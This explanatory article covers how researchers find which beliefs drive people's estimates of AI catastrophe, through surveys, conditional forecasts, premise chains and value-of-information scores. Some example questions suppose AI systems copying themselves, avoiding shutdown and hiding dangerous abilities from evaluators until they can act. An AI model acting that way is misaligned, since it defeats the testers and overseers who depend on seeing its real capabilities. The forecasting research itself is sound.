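# How researchers identify the beliefs that drive people's estimates of AI catastrophe

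## What does it mean to say that a belief drives someone's estimate of AI catastrophe?

A catastrophe estimate is the probability a person gives that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Among people who have studied AI closely, these estimates range from near zero to near certainty. The same people also disagree on other questions, such as how soon machines will match humans at most work and whether anyone will be able to control them once they do. In a small body of work since 2022, researchers have tried to establish which of these beliefs explain why a person's estimate is high or low.

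Saying that a belief "drives" an estimate can mean at least four different things, and good evidence for one may be useless for another. It helps to know first how much people's estimates differ, and how much of that difference comes from people answering different questions.

### The spread of estimates

One of the largest sets of figures comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys researchers who have published at leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the group ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The latest round began in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 respondents for analysis. The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe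 loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three pooled versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

A minority of very high answers pulls the mean well above the median of 10%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania reports that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, a quarter gave 25% or more, and the highest answers reached 100%. In percentage points, 25% is farther from the median than 1% is, with a gap of fifteen points compared with nine. As a ratio, however, 1% is farther away, because it is a tenth of the median while 25% is two and a half times the median.

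Only about one in ten of the invited researchers replied, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. The true median among AI researchers could therefore be some way from 10%. The finding that researchers disagree widely is more reliable, because several hundred respondents gave 25% or more and several hundred gave 1% or less, whatever the non-respondents would have said. Answers in the 2023 round were spread about as widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 respondents to the general question in that round gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%.

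### Fixing the question before comparing the answers

Two people can give different estimates without disagreeing if the estimates cover different periods or assume different conditions. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who formerly worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI, without giving a date, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a press report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

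The three men's estimates can't be ranked directly because they measure different things. Hubinger's covers only the next decade and Irving's has no deadline, so Hubinger could agree with Irving entirely and expect most of the danger to come later. Williams's figure is a conditional probability, which assumes no regulation or slowdown. His overall estimate would also depend on how likely he thinks regulation or a slowdown is, and how much risk would remain in that case. If he gave even odds to a slowdown and put the remaining risk at 6% (both figures are invented), his overall estimate would be 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 6% = 38%, which is lower than Irving's.

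The definition of "catastrophe" matters as much as the dates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a Delphi study, a survey with several rounds between which experts can revise their answers. Its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than 100 billion US dollars. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, has asked about a much larger AI catastrophe, one that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to a Bloomberg article relayed by Insider.gr. Without contradicting themselves, someone could give a 30% chance of the first kind of catastrophe, 5% of the second and 1% of extinction.

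Smaller changes in wording also affect estimates. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts used three versions of its extinction question: one about AI advances in general, one about human inability to control advanced AI, and one about AI advances within the next 100 years. The share of respondents who gave more than 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% depending on the version, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In the 2022 round, the median estimate was 10% for extinction through a failure to control AI but 5% for extinction from AI of any kind, according to *2022 AI expert survey results*. No one could consistently hold both estimates, because the second category includes the first. But different people answered the two questions, so the medians don't show that anyone held both, and it would be a mistake to attribute the gap to a difference in beliefs about AI.

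Several such differences can affect a single comparison. Before a public event at Harvard University, survey organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. The median answer fell in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists four likely reasons for the gap: the audience was self-selected, the organisers had added a remark about "unimpeded" development to the question, the audience chose from ranges whereas the researchers typed a number, and the surveys were more than two years apart. Nobody can say how much of the roughly tenfold gap reflects differences in belief.

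Most published estimates "aren't directly comparable", the compiler of a database of them warned in *Existential risk from AI survey results*. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, for instance, covers the next 100 years, while Joseph Carlsmith's covers the period before 2070 and only one type of scenario. Research on the beliefs behind estimates therefore has to begin by asking everyone a single ultimate question (U for short) in the same words. The question must specify the event, its cause and a deadline, as in "Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100?"

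### The disagreement that remained in 2022

The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, met that condition. It brought together superforecasters, whose past predictions on political, economic and other questions had been unusually accurate, and experts on particular risks. Both groups answered the same questions with the same deadlines. They then tried to persuade each other with arguments and could revise their forecasts.

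Superforecasters and experts often agreed about near-term developments in AI, but Kauk notes that the experts' estimates of extinction risk were roughly ten times higher. Months of argument did little to reduce the difference.

This result made the search for underlying beliefs a research problem in its own right. Differences in wording could not explain the gap between the two groups, and neither, it seems, could ignorance of the other side's arguments. The groups also had broadly similar expectations for the next few years. Their disagreement had to come from a later step in the reasoning, such as their views on how societies respond to danger or how far to trust a long argument about unprecedented events. The tournament was not designed to identify the source, and the Institute followed it in 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people from both camps, to look for it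 directly.

### Four claims about one person

Take an invented researcher, Vera, who puts the ultimate question at 20%. She also thinks it 80% likely that AI will surpass humans at nearly all intellectual work by 2060. Call this event C. When asked how the two are connected, she says that the probability of catastrophe by 2100 is 24% if C happens and 4% if it does not. Her figures fit together:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C) = 0.8 × 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.20

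Does her belief about timing drive her estimate?

In the weakest sense, the question is whether the belief is a correlate, meaning that people who hold it tend to give higher (or lower) estimates, whatever the reason. Correlation is the tendency of two quantities to rise and fall together across a group, so Vera's own numbers cannot establish it. It takes a sample. Suppose that she is one of 100 respondents, half of whom belong to circles where people discuss AI risk a great deal:

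| | Expect C by 2060 | Do not expect C by 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Inside these circles | 40 people, average estimate 20% | 10 people, average estimate 20% |
| Outside them | 10 people, average estimate 5% | 40 people, average estimate 5% |
| Everyone | 50 people, average estimate 17% | 50 people, average estimate 8% |

Respondents who expect C give estimates nine points higher on average. But expecting C makes no difference to the estimate among people inside the circles or among people outside them. Membership is a confounder because it affects both the belief about timing and the estimate, which makes the two correlated. A correlation can also arise because people who are already alarmed about AI become more willing to believe that it will arrive soon.

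A belief is a component of an estimate if the person calculates the estimate from it. Vera's 80% is a component of her 20%, as the equation shows. But a belief can be a component of an estimate without mattering much to it. Vera may also be 99% sure that governments will not ban advanced AI worldwide before 2030, and a careful version of her calculation would include that figure. If she thinks a ban would reduce the risk to 2%, then learning that no ban had come would raise her estimate only from 20% to about 20.2%.

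A question is a crux for Vera if learning its answer would move her estimate a lot. If she learned that C will happen, her estimate would rise four points, to 24%; if she learned that it will not, her estimate would fall sixteen points, to 4%. She gives C an 80% chance, so she should expect an average shift, up or down, of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 16 = 6.4 points. The same calculation for the ban gives about 0.4 points. A question can also be a crux without being a component. Vera may never have considered whether an AI system will copy itself to computers outside its developer's control by 2030. If asked, she might put the chance at 10% and say that her estimate would rise to 38% if it happened and fall to 18% if it did not.

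The strongest claim is that the belief is a driver, meaning that if Vera had held a different belief about timing, all else equal, her estimate would have been different. If she had thought C only 30% likely, her equation would have given 0.3 × 0.24 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.10, half her actual figure. If she derived her estimate from her belief about timing, that is roughly what she would have said. But perhaps she settled on 20% years ago, when most of her colleagues gave about that figure, and put the calculation together later to explain herself. In that case, she might have kept her 20% and raised the 24% to 57% so that the equation still gave that result. Her written calculation looks the same in both histories, although the belief is a driver only in the first.

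A driver may not appear in the calculation. A bad experience at a company that cut corners on safety could have raised Vera's estimate to 24% even if she never listed it as a reason. Learning that C is false also differs from having doubted it all along. Vera's 4% for a world without C reflects what else she would infer about that world, such as that governments had probably stepped in. The claim that C drives her estimate is about what the estimate would be if she doubted C but kept her other beliefs.

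### Which method supports which claim

| Method | What researchers collect | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on a sample of experts | Beliefs and estimates from many people | Correlate |
| Sorting respondents into worldview types | Answers to many questions from many people | Correlate, for a whole bundle of beliefs |
| Breaking an estimate into steps | A probability for each step | Component |
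| Conditional forecasting | A person's estimate if C happens and if it does not | Crux |
| Scoring by value of information | Conditional forecasts and the probability of C | Strength of a crux |
| Changing a belief, by experiment or through events | Estimates with and without the change | Driver |

Regression is the easiest method to over-interpret. It fits an equation that predicts the catastrophe estimate from several other quantities at once. Each predictor's coefficient shows how much estimates differ between respondents who differ on that predictor but are alike on the others in the equation. In the table of 100 respondents, the belief about timing has a coefficient of nine points when it is the only predictor, but zero once membership of the circles is added. This correction is possible only because someone recorded membership. A researcher who hadn't asked about it would have reported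 the nine points and could not have discovered the problem from the data. The worldview types that Severin Field used in a survey of AI experts have the same limitation, because a confounder can affect both a whole set of beliefs and the catastrophe estimate.

Conditional forecasts avoid this problem because they compare Vera with herself, not with other people. But they require her to predict how she would respond to news she has not received, and she may be wrong. Researchers can still check her figures for consistency. If she gives 80%, 24% and 4% as before but states an overall estimate of 35%, that estimate cannot have come from those figures, even if she believes it did.

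Only the last row of the table directly concerns which beliefs drive an estimate. It is also the hardest to study, because researchers have to change one belief without disturbing the others or wait for events to change it. A conditional forecast takes a few minutes and needs only one respondent, which is largely why researchers looked for cruxes first.

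## What can conditional forecasts reveal about why two people disagree?

Two people who disagree about the ultimate question may expect different events before 2100, or they may expect the same events but disagree about how dangerous those would be. Researchers can tell these situations apart by asking each person for a conditional forecast, P(U | C), which is the probability of catastrophe (U) if a particular event (C) happens. Suppose the two people argue about how soon AI will be able to improve its own code. If both think catastrophe would be likely once it could, they disagree only about whether and when AI will gain that ability. If one of them would still think catastrophe unlikely, agreeing on a date would do little to resolve their disagreement.

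Marcus Williams's 70% is a conditional forecast for a world without regulation or a slowdown, not his overall estimate. Growiec and Prettner (2026) distinguish the two kinds of estimate in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They write p(doom) for the probability of human extinction, typically within this century, and p(doom|TAI) for that probability once transformative AI has arrived, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans.

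### Three answers and a derived fourth

For its 2023 adversarial collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were much less so. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe how the two groups made their conditional forecasts. The ultimate question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and for each candidate crux a participant gave P(U), P(C) and P(U | C). The researchers did not ask what the participant would think if C did not happen. They calculated that from the other three numbers:

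P(U | not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)) / (1 − P(C))

This rearranges the equation behind Vera's 20%. Multiplying her 80% for C by her 24% for catastrophe given C accounts for 19.2 of the 20 percentage points. Dividing the remaining 0.8 points by her 20% probability of not having C gives a 4% probability of catastrophe without C.

Some combinations of answers are inconsistent with the formula. For example, a hypothetical skeptic might put the probability of catastrophe (U) at 0.1%, see a 5% chance that superforecasters will adopt a much higher estimate by 2030 (C), and say that they would then raise their own estimate to 5%. Those cases alone would contribute 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, more than twice the skeptic's total, so P(U | not C) would have to be negative. In general, P(U | C) cannot exceed P(U) divided by P(C), so people with very low estimates cannot consistently think it likely that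 they will become much more worried.

One member of the skeptical group ran into this constraint on a call. The participant guessed there was about a 50% chance they would change their forecast within seven years, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. They then realised that if they expected to raise their forecast, it might already be too low, and decided to multiply the forecast by ten.

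When someone's answers were impossible, Rosenberg and colleagues asked for a revision. They dropped six of 647 sets because the person declined or the new answers were also impossible. They dropped another seven because the derived probability was exactly 0% or 100%, which is possible but hardly believable for such questions. That only 13 sets failed suggests that participants understood the task, but the test is lenient. Someone who picked all three probabilities at random, with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely, would pass about half the time.

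The test also cannot detect a change of mind. In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, Molly (2025), who works at the forecasting platform Metaculus, proposes asking for the fourth number as well. In her example, an expert first puts U at 10%. The expert then estimates the probability of a related event, O, and the probability of U with and without O. Together, these estimates imply a 13% probability for U. Molly treats the mismatch as informative, because thinking about O has changed the expert's view of U.

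Deriving the fourth number from the other three would hide that change. Suppose the expert gave a probability of 25% for O, 28% for U if O happens and 8% for U if it does not (these three figures are invented). Together they imply a 13% probability of U. A researcher who had recorded only the original 10%, the 25% and the 28% would have calculated a 4% probability of U without O, half of what the expert believes, and the four numbers would still have passed the consistency check.

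The derived number can even change whether a crux appears to raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. A concerned participant whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Yael (all names are aliases) gave a 33% chance that by 2030 an AI system would be able to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. Yael put catastrophe at 21% if that happened. With an overall estimate of 17.5%, the formula gives 15.8% for a world without such a system, so the system appears to raise the risk. But another of the published calculations uses 22.9% as Yael's overall estimate. With that figure, the formula gives 23.8%, and the system appears to lower the risk.

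The numbers that participants did give were not very stable either. When the concerned group had about ten minutes to consider a future in which AI causes two large and escalating disasters by 2030, their median probability of catastrophe was 37%. With about an hour for nearly the same question, it was 17%. Their median estimate at the start of the project had been 25%, so considering the disasters raised it in the shorter exercise and lowered it in the longer one. One participant's answer was 90% and another's was 6%.

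Researchers are unlikely to find out who is good at conditional forecasting. If C never happens, nobody learns whether P(U | C) was sensible, and even if C does happen, U may not be resolved until 2100. Researchers can at least compare how people expect to react to news with how they do react. Rosenberg and colleagues found that concerned participants often expected particular AI policies to change their estimates little, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project and cited the response of policymakers or the public to AI risk.

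### Riley and Flint exchange a belief

Riley, from the concerned group, and Flint, from the skeptical group, both forecast whether evaluators would conclude that leading AI models can devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The conclusion had to come by the end of 2030 from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or from a similar project.

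| | Riley | Flint |
|---|---|---|
| P(C): the testers reach this conclusion | 55% | 1% |
| P(U \| C): catastrophe if they do | 35% | 1.30% |
| P(U \| not C): catastrophe if they do not (derived) | 23.89% | 1.10% |
| P(U): catastrophe overall | 30% | 1.10% |

Riley thinks C is 55 times as likely as Flint does, which makes it tempting to blame C for their disagreement about catastrophe. One way to check is to give each of them the other's P(C) and leave everything else alone. Rosenberg and colleagues publish the figures in the table but not this exchange, which is simple arithmetic on them:

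Riley with Flint's P(C): 0.01 × 35% + 0.99 × 23.89% = 24.0%

Flint with Riley's P(C): 0.55 × 1.30% + 0.45 × 1.10% = 1.21%

Riley's estimate falls six points and Flint's rises by about a tenth of a point. They began 28.9 points apart, so most of their disagreement must be about how dangerous the world would be with or without these capabilities. No belief about C could make their estimates match. Riley's would be at least 23.89% even if Riley were certain that the testers would find nothing, and Flint's would be at most 1.30% even if Flint were certain that they would find everything.

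How much of the gap to credit to C is less clear. Changing Riley's belief closes 21% of it, while changing Flint's closes 0.4%. The reason is that Riley's estimate depends on C much more than Flint's does, and nothing in the figures makes one person's conditionals the right ones to use. The scale matters too. Riley's estimate is about 27 times Flint's, and on a logarithmic scale, which measures ratios, the two exchanges close 7% and 3% of the gap. (The 23% that Rosenberg and colleagues report for this pair measures something else: how much the disagreement should shrink once both learn the answer.)

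Rounding adds more uncertainty. If Riley's 30% was rounded from a value between 27.5% and 32.5%, the derived figure of 23.89% could be anywhere from 18.3% to 29.4%. Replacing Riley's P(C) with Flint's would then close between 10% and 34% of the gap. That range is too wide to give a precise share, but most of the disagreement would remain anywhere within it.

Rosenberg and colleagues invented a pair of forecasters to show what a strong crux looks like. Alice puts extinction from AI at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI causes "transformative" economic growth by 2030, and at less than 1% if it does not. But Alice gives that growth a 1% chance, while Bob gives it 44%. Either could close almost the whole gap by adopting the other's probability for growth, which would raise Alice's estimate to 39.7% or lower Bob's to 1.6%.

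The two real groups' median forecasts look more like Riley and Flint's than Alice and Bob's. On all 37 crux questions, the skeptical group's median probability of catastrophe was at most 1.5% and the concerned group's was at least 2%, whichever way the question turned out. The researchers asked about each crux separately and not about several surprising outcomes happening together, so a combination of outcomes might bring the groups' forecasts closer together than any single one did.

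Swapping two groups' probabilities can also show why a crux seems unimportant to one of them. Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated how much each group should expect to learn from every question, using the other group's median probability that the event in question would occur. For the skeptics, this estimates how much the concerned group would expect them to learn. The question about dangerous capabilities rose from eighth to second in the skeptics' ranking. It had ranked low largely because the skeptics did not expect such capabilities to be found, though many of them would take that finding seriously.

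### Chains of premises

Some people reach an estimate through several conditional forecasts in a row. Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI has six premises. Roughly, they are that by 2070 it will be feasible to build AI systems that plan and act strategically; that people will have strong incentives to build them; that it will be much harder to make such systems safe than to make unsafe ones that look attractive; that some will seek power in highly damaging ways; that this will end with humanity permanently losing control; and that the loss will be an existential catastrophe. Each premise takes the earlier ones as given, so the probability of the whole scenario is the product of six numbers:

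P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

When two people fill in the same chain, logarithms show which premises account for the difference between their totals. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the ratio between the totals splits into one contribution per premise. Here are two invented respondents:

| Premise | Respondent A | Respondent B | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
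| Feasible | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 6% |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 2% |
| Hard to make safe | 60% | 20% | 3.0 | 23% |
| Damaging power-seeking | 75% | 30% | 2.5 | 19% |
| Permanent loss of control | 50% | 5% | 10.0 | 48% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 1.1 | 1% |
| Whole chain | 15.4% | 0.13% | 119 | 100% |

The respondents are 45 points apart on both damaging power-seeking (75% versus 30%) and permanent loss of control (50% versus 5%). But loss of control contributes two and a half times as much to the gap, because the difference on that question divides the total by ten, while the difference on power-seeking divides it by only two and a half. Unlike the shares for Riley and Flint, these shares do not depend on whose other answers a researcher holds fixed.

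That advantage comes from the strong assumption that the scenario stops as soon as one premise fails. If the testers' finding were a required step towards catastrophe, Riley's estimate would be 0.55 × 35% = 19.25%. But Riley's estimate is 30%, and the other 10.75 points come from worlds in which the testers never reach that conclusion. Making the same assumption for Flint would give 0.01 × 1.30% = 0.013%, about one eightieth of Flint's actual estimate. Riley's total would then appear to be nearly 1,500 times Flint's, when it is actually 27 times as large.

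The groups also disagreed about whether long chains give misleading totals. Several skeptics, including Flint, argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong in succession, and that such sequences are improbable. Teshi, a concerned participant, replied that concerned people tend to list the things that must go right for humanity to survive, and multiply those. Growiec and Prettner reason similarly about alignment, writing that there is only one way to specify the right goals for a transformative AI and many ways to get them wrong.

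A person's estimate can depend on whether they are asked about the steps towards catastrophe or the steps towards survival. Someone who gives 70% to each of six steps towards catastrophe gets a 12% chance of catastrophe (0.7⁶). If the six steps lead to survival instead, the same answers give a 12% chance of survival and therefore an 88% chance of catastrophe. In both cases, the person may have chosen 70% only because each step seemed likely but not certain. A researcher could test for this by asking the same person to complete both chains. If catastrophe and survival each came to 12%, the answers would be inconsistent, because the two probabilities should add up to 100%.

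Multiplying the probabilities introduces no bias if every step is necessary and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. People often fail to make that assumption. A world in which AI has already proved hard to make safe is probably also one in which it is more likely to seek power, so the later probabilities should be higher than they would be from today's standpoint. If the first of six steps has a 70% chance and each later one has a 90% chance once the earlier steps have happened, the total is 41%, but someone who gives every step 70% gets 12%. Reluctance to sound certain also lowers the total. Six steps at 95% give 74%, but a cautious person who writes 85% for each gets 38%. The same reluctance raises the total when someone writes 5% for a step they consider almost impossible.

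One skeptic in the 2023 project put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.2%, but the same person's answers to a chain of questions from Carlsmith multiplied out to about a hundredth of that, or 0.002%. The participant thought the two end points meant the same thing despite their different wording, and admitted to having raised the direct estimate as a hedge, partly because the events were so far away and partly out of dislike for forecasting 0%. The mismatch shows that the participant had not derived the 0.2% from the chain, but it doesn't show that the chain's result was too low, since the direct estimate may have been too high. After noticing the difference, the participant lowered the direct estimate to 0.1%, still about fifty times what the chain implied.

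### What an event would cause and what it would indicate

A person can answer a conditional question in two ways. They can imagine that C happens while everything else stays the same, and consider only what C would cause. Or they can imagine learning in 2030 that C has happened, and consider everything the news would indicate about the world. Rosenberg and colleagues did not specify which they wanted, but concluded from participants' written explanations that most had taken the second approach.

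In their example, the US government passes a set of proposed AI rules by 2030. The rules might reduce the risk, but perhaps the government passed them because AI had begun to look alarming. So a forecaster could be more worried after hearing the news without thinking that the rules do any harm.

Invented numbers show how far apart the two answers can be. Nora thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will look alarming by 2030, and that regulation is much more likely if it does:

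| AI in 2030 | Nora's probability | Chance of regulation | Catastrophe with regulation | Catastrophe without regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks alarming | 30% | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Does not look alarming | 70% | 10% | 4% | 5% |

In both rows, regulation makes catastrophe less likely. But if Nora learns that regulation has passed, she will suspect that AI looks alarming, and her estimate will be 24%. If she learns it has not passed, her estimate will be 8%. A researcher who knew only those two figures might think she opposed regulation. To find out what she thinks regulation would do, the researcher would have to ask her to imagine it imposed or blocked regardless of how AI looked. Her answers would then be 11.8% with regulation and 15.5% without it.

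This is the same confounding problem as in the sample of 100 respondents, but within one person's beliefs. What AI is like in 2030 affects both the chance of regulation and the chance of catastrophe. Comparing one person's forecasts with each other removes the differences between people, but not the connections she sees between events.

The same event can move two well-informed people in opposite directions because they take it as evidence of different things. Ume, a concerned participant at 60%, would drop to 3% if METR or a similar group reported the capabilities in Riley and Flint's question. Ume reasoned that a dangerous system would probably hide its abilities from testers until it could act on them, so a harmless demonstration would suggest that the system was on humanity's side. Gus, a skeptic at 0.5%, would rise to 5%, above Ume's new estimate, because the report would suggest that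 developers were on the way to autonomous systems that are hard to control.

Vincent and Stella, both in the concerned group, differed in the same way about whether world output would leap by more than 15% in a single year by 2070:

| | Vincent | Stella |
|---|---|---|
| P(C): such growth happens | 35% | 52% |
| P(U \| C): catastrophe if it does | 60% | 1% |
| P(U \| not C): catastrophe if it does not (derived) | 13.9% | 19.8% |

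Vincent thought such growth would be a sign that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella had noticed that the question's small print excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so growth that counted would mean people had learned to control very powerful systems. Part of their disagreement may therefore be about what C means, which we couldn't tell from their numbers alone.

Their figures imply overall estimates of about 30% for Vincent and 10% for Stella. If Vincent adopted Stella's belief about growth, P(C), his estimate would rise to 38%, widening the gap between them. If Stella instead adopted Vincent's, her estimate would rise to 13%, narrowing the gap.

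A deeper weakness of the exchange is that it can misidentify the source of a disagreement when people answer in terms of what C would indicate. Suppose that Nora's colleague Omar agrees with every number in her table except one: he gives AI only a 10% chance of looking alarming by 2030. His overall estimate is 7.6%, against her 13.0%. He also gives regulation a 17% chance of passing, against her 31%, and his estimates are lower than hers both if it passes (16% against 24%) and if it doesn't (6% against 8%). A researcher who exchanged their probabilities for regulation would attribute either 27% or 42% of the gap to their disagreement about whether it will pass, and the rest to disagreement about how dangerous the world would be with or without it.

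Nora and Omar agree completely about what regulation does and about how dangerous each kind of world would be. Their forecasts differ only because they disagree about how AI will look in 2030. Riley and Flint may also differ on some underlying belief that affects both their P(C) and their conditionals, and the figures they gave don't rule this out. Molly suggests that people put their own probabilities into one another's models. If Omar filled in Nora's table, they would find their disagreement in its first column.

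## How is a crux scored by its value of information?

Conditional forecasts on 37 candidate cruxes produce more than a hundred numbers for each participant, and a researcher can't tell just by looking at them which questions matter most. Rosenberg and colleagues reduced each participant's answers about a crux to a single score, the value of information (VOI). It measures how much a person expects their probability for the ultimate question (U) to move, on a logarithmic scale, when they learn the answer to a candidate crux (C).

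In decision analysis, "value of information" means an amount of money. In an example from *Value of Information*, by van Dorp and Mazzuchi (2006), a client expects to make 580 without a clairvoyant's advice and 1,000 with it, so the advice is worth up to 420. The score for cruxes doesn't measure profit, so a question can score highly even if nobody would act differently after learning the answer.

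### From a forecaster's score to a crux's score

The definition starts from the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts. This score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The highest possible score is zero, which a forecaster gets by giving that outcome a probability of 100%.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate VOI with a hypothetical forecaster called Alice (not the Alice who disagrees with Bob), who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%. With base-10 logarithms, she will score log 0.2 = −0.699 if catastrophe happens and log 0.8 = −0.097 if it does not. By her own probabilities, her expected score is 0.2 × (−0.699) + 0.8 × (−0.097) = −0.217. An oracle who told her the answer to U would raise her expected score to zero, a gain of 0.217. This gain is the entropy of her belief about U, a measure of how uncertain she is. It is greatest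 for someone at 50% and zero for someone at 0% or 100%.

Learning the answer to C gives Alice part of what the oracle would give her. VOI is the improvement in her score on U that she expects from learning C, and percent of maximum (POM) is that improvement as a share of the oracle's. In symbols:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

D(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

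POM = VOI / entropy of U

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. According to *Scoring alternative forecast distributions*, it is the amount by which someone who believes p expects the forecast p to outscore the forecast q. If the news would not change a person's estimate, p equals q and D is zero.

Alice gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show behaviour aimed at copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Her estimate would be 28% if that happened and 15.7% if it did not. The calculation takes four steps:

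1. If C happens: D(0.28, 0.20) = 0.28 × log(0.28 / 0.20) + 0.72 × log(0.72 / 0.80) = 0.04092 − 0.03295 = 0.00797
2. If C does not happen: D(0.157, 0.20) = 0.157 × log(0.157 / 0.20) + 0.843 × log(0.843 / 0.80) = −0.01653 + 0.01920 = 0.00267
3. VOI = 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045
4. POM = 0.00453 / 0.2173 = 2.08%

Molly and her collaborator Rajashree Agrawal publish the same calculation as code in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*. A comment in the code gives the unit as bits, which would require base-2 logarithms, but the code uses base 10. Alice's VOI would be 0.0150 in bits. The choice of base changes every VOI by the same factor, so it doesn't affect POM or the ranking of cruxes.

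More importantly, Molly and Agrawal, unlike Rosenberg and colleagues, do not require the four probabilities to be consistent. For the expert whose estimate went from 10% to 13% while answering, the invented figures used earlier give a score of 0.0146. About a seventh of that comes from the change in estimate, and the rest from what the expert expects to learn from the event. Because Rosenberg and colleagues derived the fourth probability, their scores include only what the expert expects to learn.

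### How much is 2% of the maximum?

The Forecasting Research Institute says in its summary of *Conditional Trees* (2024), a study of how to generate forecasting questions, that it came to prefer POM because a raw VOI is hard to interpret. POM also takes some getting used to, because a crux can score low even when most people would consider the event major news. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a crux that scores about 5% of the maximum for someone whose estimate is 25%. The event has a 20% chance of happening, and the person's estimate would fall to about 6% if it happened and rise to about 30% if it did not.

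Scores are low partly because VOI grows roughly with the square of the shift when the shift is modest. If the news about self-copying AI raised Alice's estimate to 24% instead of 28%, the rise would be half as large and her VOI about a quarter as large. An estimate that rests on many small considerations may therefore have no high-scoring crux. A POM of 2% also doesn't mean that the crux accounts for 2% of her estimate.

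The squaring makes the scores sensitive to rounding too. Suppose Alice is answering quickly and gives a multiple of five instead of 28%:

| Alice's answer for P(U \| C) | Derived P(U \| not C) | POM |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17.3% | 0.8% |
| 28% | 15.7% | 2.1% |
| 30% | 14.6% | 3.2% |

Her opinion is the same in all three rows, but the highest score is four times the lowest. Most of the 2023 forecasts were "flash" forecasts, on which participants spent about ten minutes, so small differences between two cruxes' scores deserve little weight.

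### Scoring a disagreement

VOI concerns one person, so to find questions that might bring two people closer to agreement, Rosenberg and colleagues used a second score, the value of discrimination (VOD). It compares how much the two disagree about U now with how much they should expect to disagree once they both know the answer to C.

The formula adds two divergences: what the first person would gain in logarithmic score by switching to the second's view if the second is right, and what the second would gain by switching if the first is right. For two people with estimates a and b, the sum simplifies to a product:

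disagreement(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a) = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

VOD = disagreement now − [w × disagreement if C happens + (1 − w) × disagreement if it does not]

The weight w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for C. To calculate it, Rosenberg and colleagues convert each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiply the two odds, take the square root and convert the result back into a probability. Dividing VOD by the present disagreement gives a percent of maximum, which would reach 100% if the two people were sure to agree completely afterwards.

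Alice and Bob, the invented pair who agreed about what rapid economic growth would mean but not about how likely it was, are close to that ideal. Their estimates of 1% and 40% give a disagreement of 0.39 × (−0.176 + 1.996) = 0.710. If the growth happens, both estimates rise to 90% and the disagreement is zero. If it doesn't, the estimates fall to about 0.1% and 0.7%, and the disagreement is 0.005. Alice gives the growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. These combine into a weight of 8.2%, so the expected disagreement is 0.918 × 0.005, or just under 0.005. VOD is therefore 0.710 − 0.005 = 0.705, or 99.3% of the maximum.

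The same arithmetic gives the 23% reduction in disagreement reported for Riley and Flint, who put the chance that testers would find dangerous capabilities in AI at 55% and 1%, respectively. These probabilities combine into a weight of 10%. Their disagreement is now 0.458. It would grow to 0.543 if the testers found the capabilities, because Riley's estimate would rise much more than Flint's, and shrink to 0.331 if they did not. Weighting these two values at 10% and 90% gives an expected disagreement of 0.352, which is 23% below the current level.

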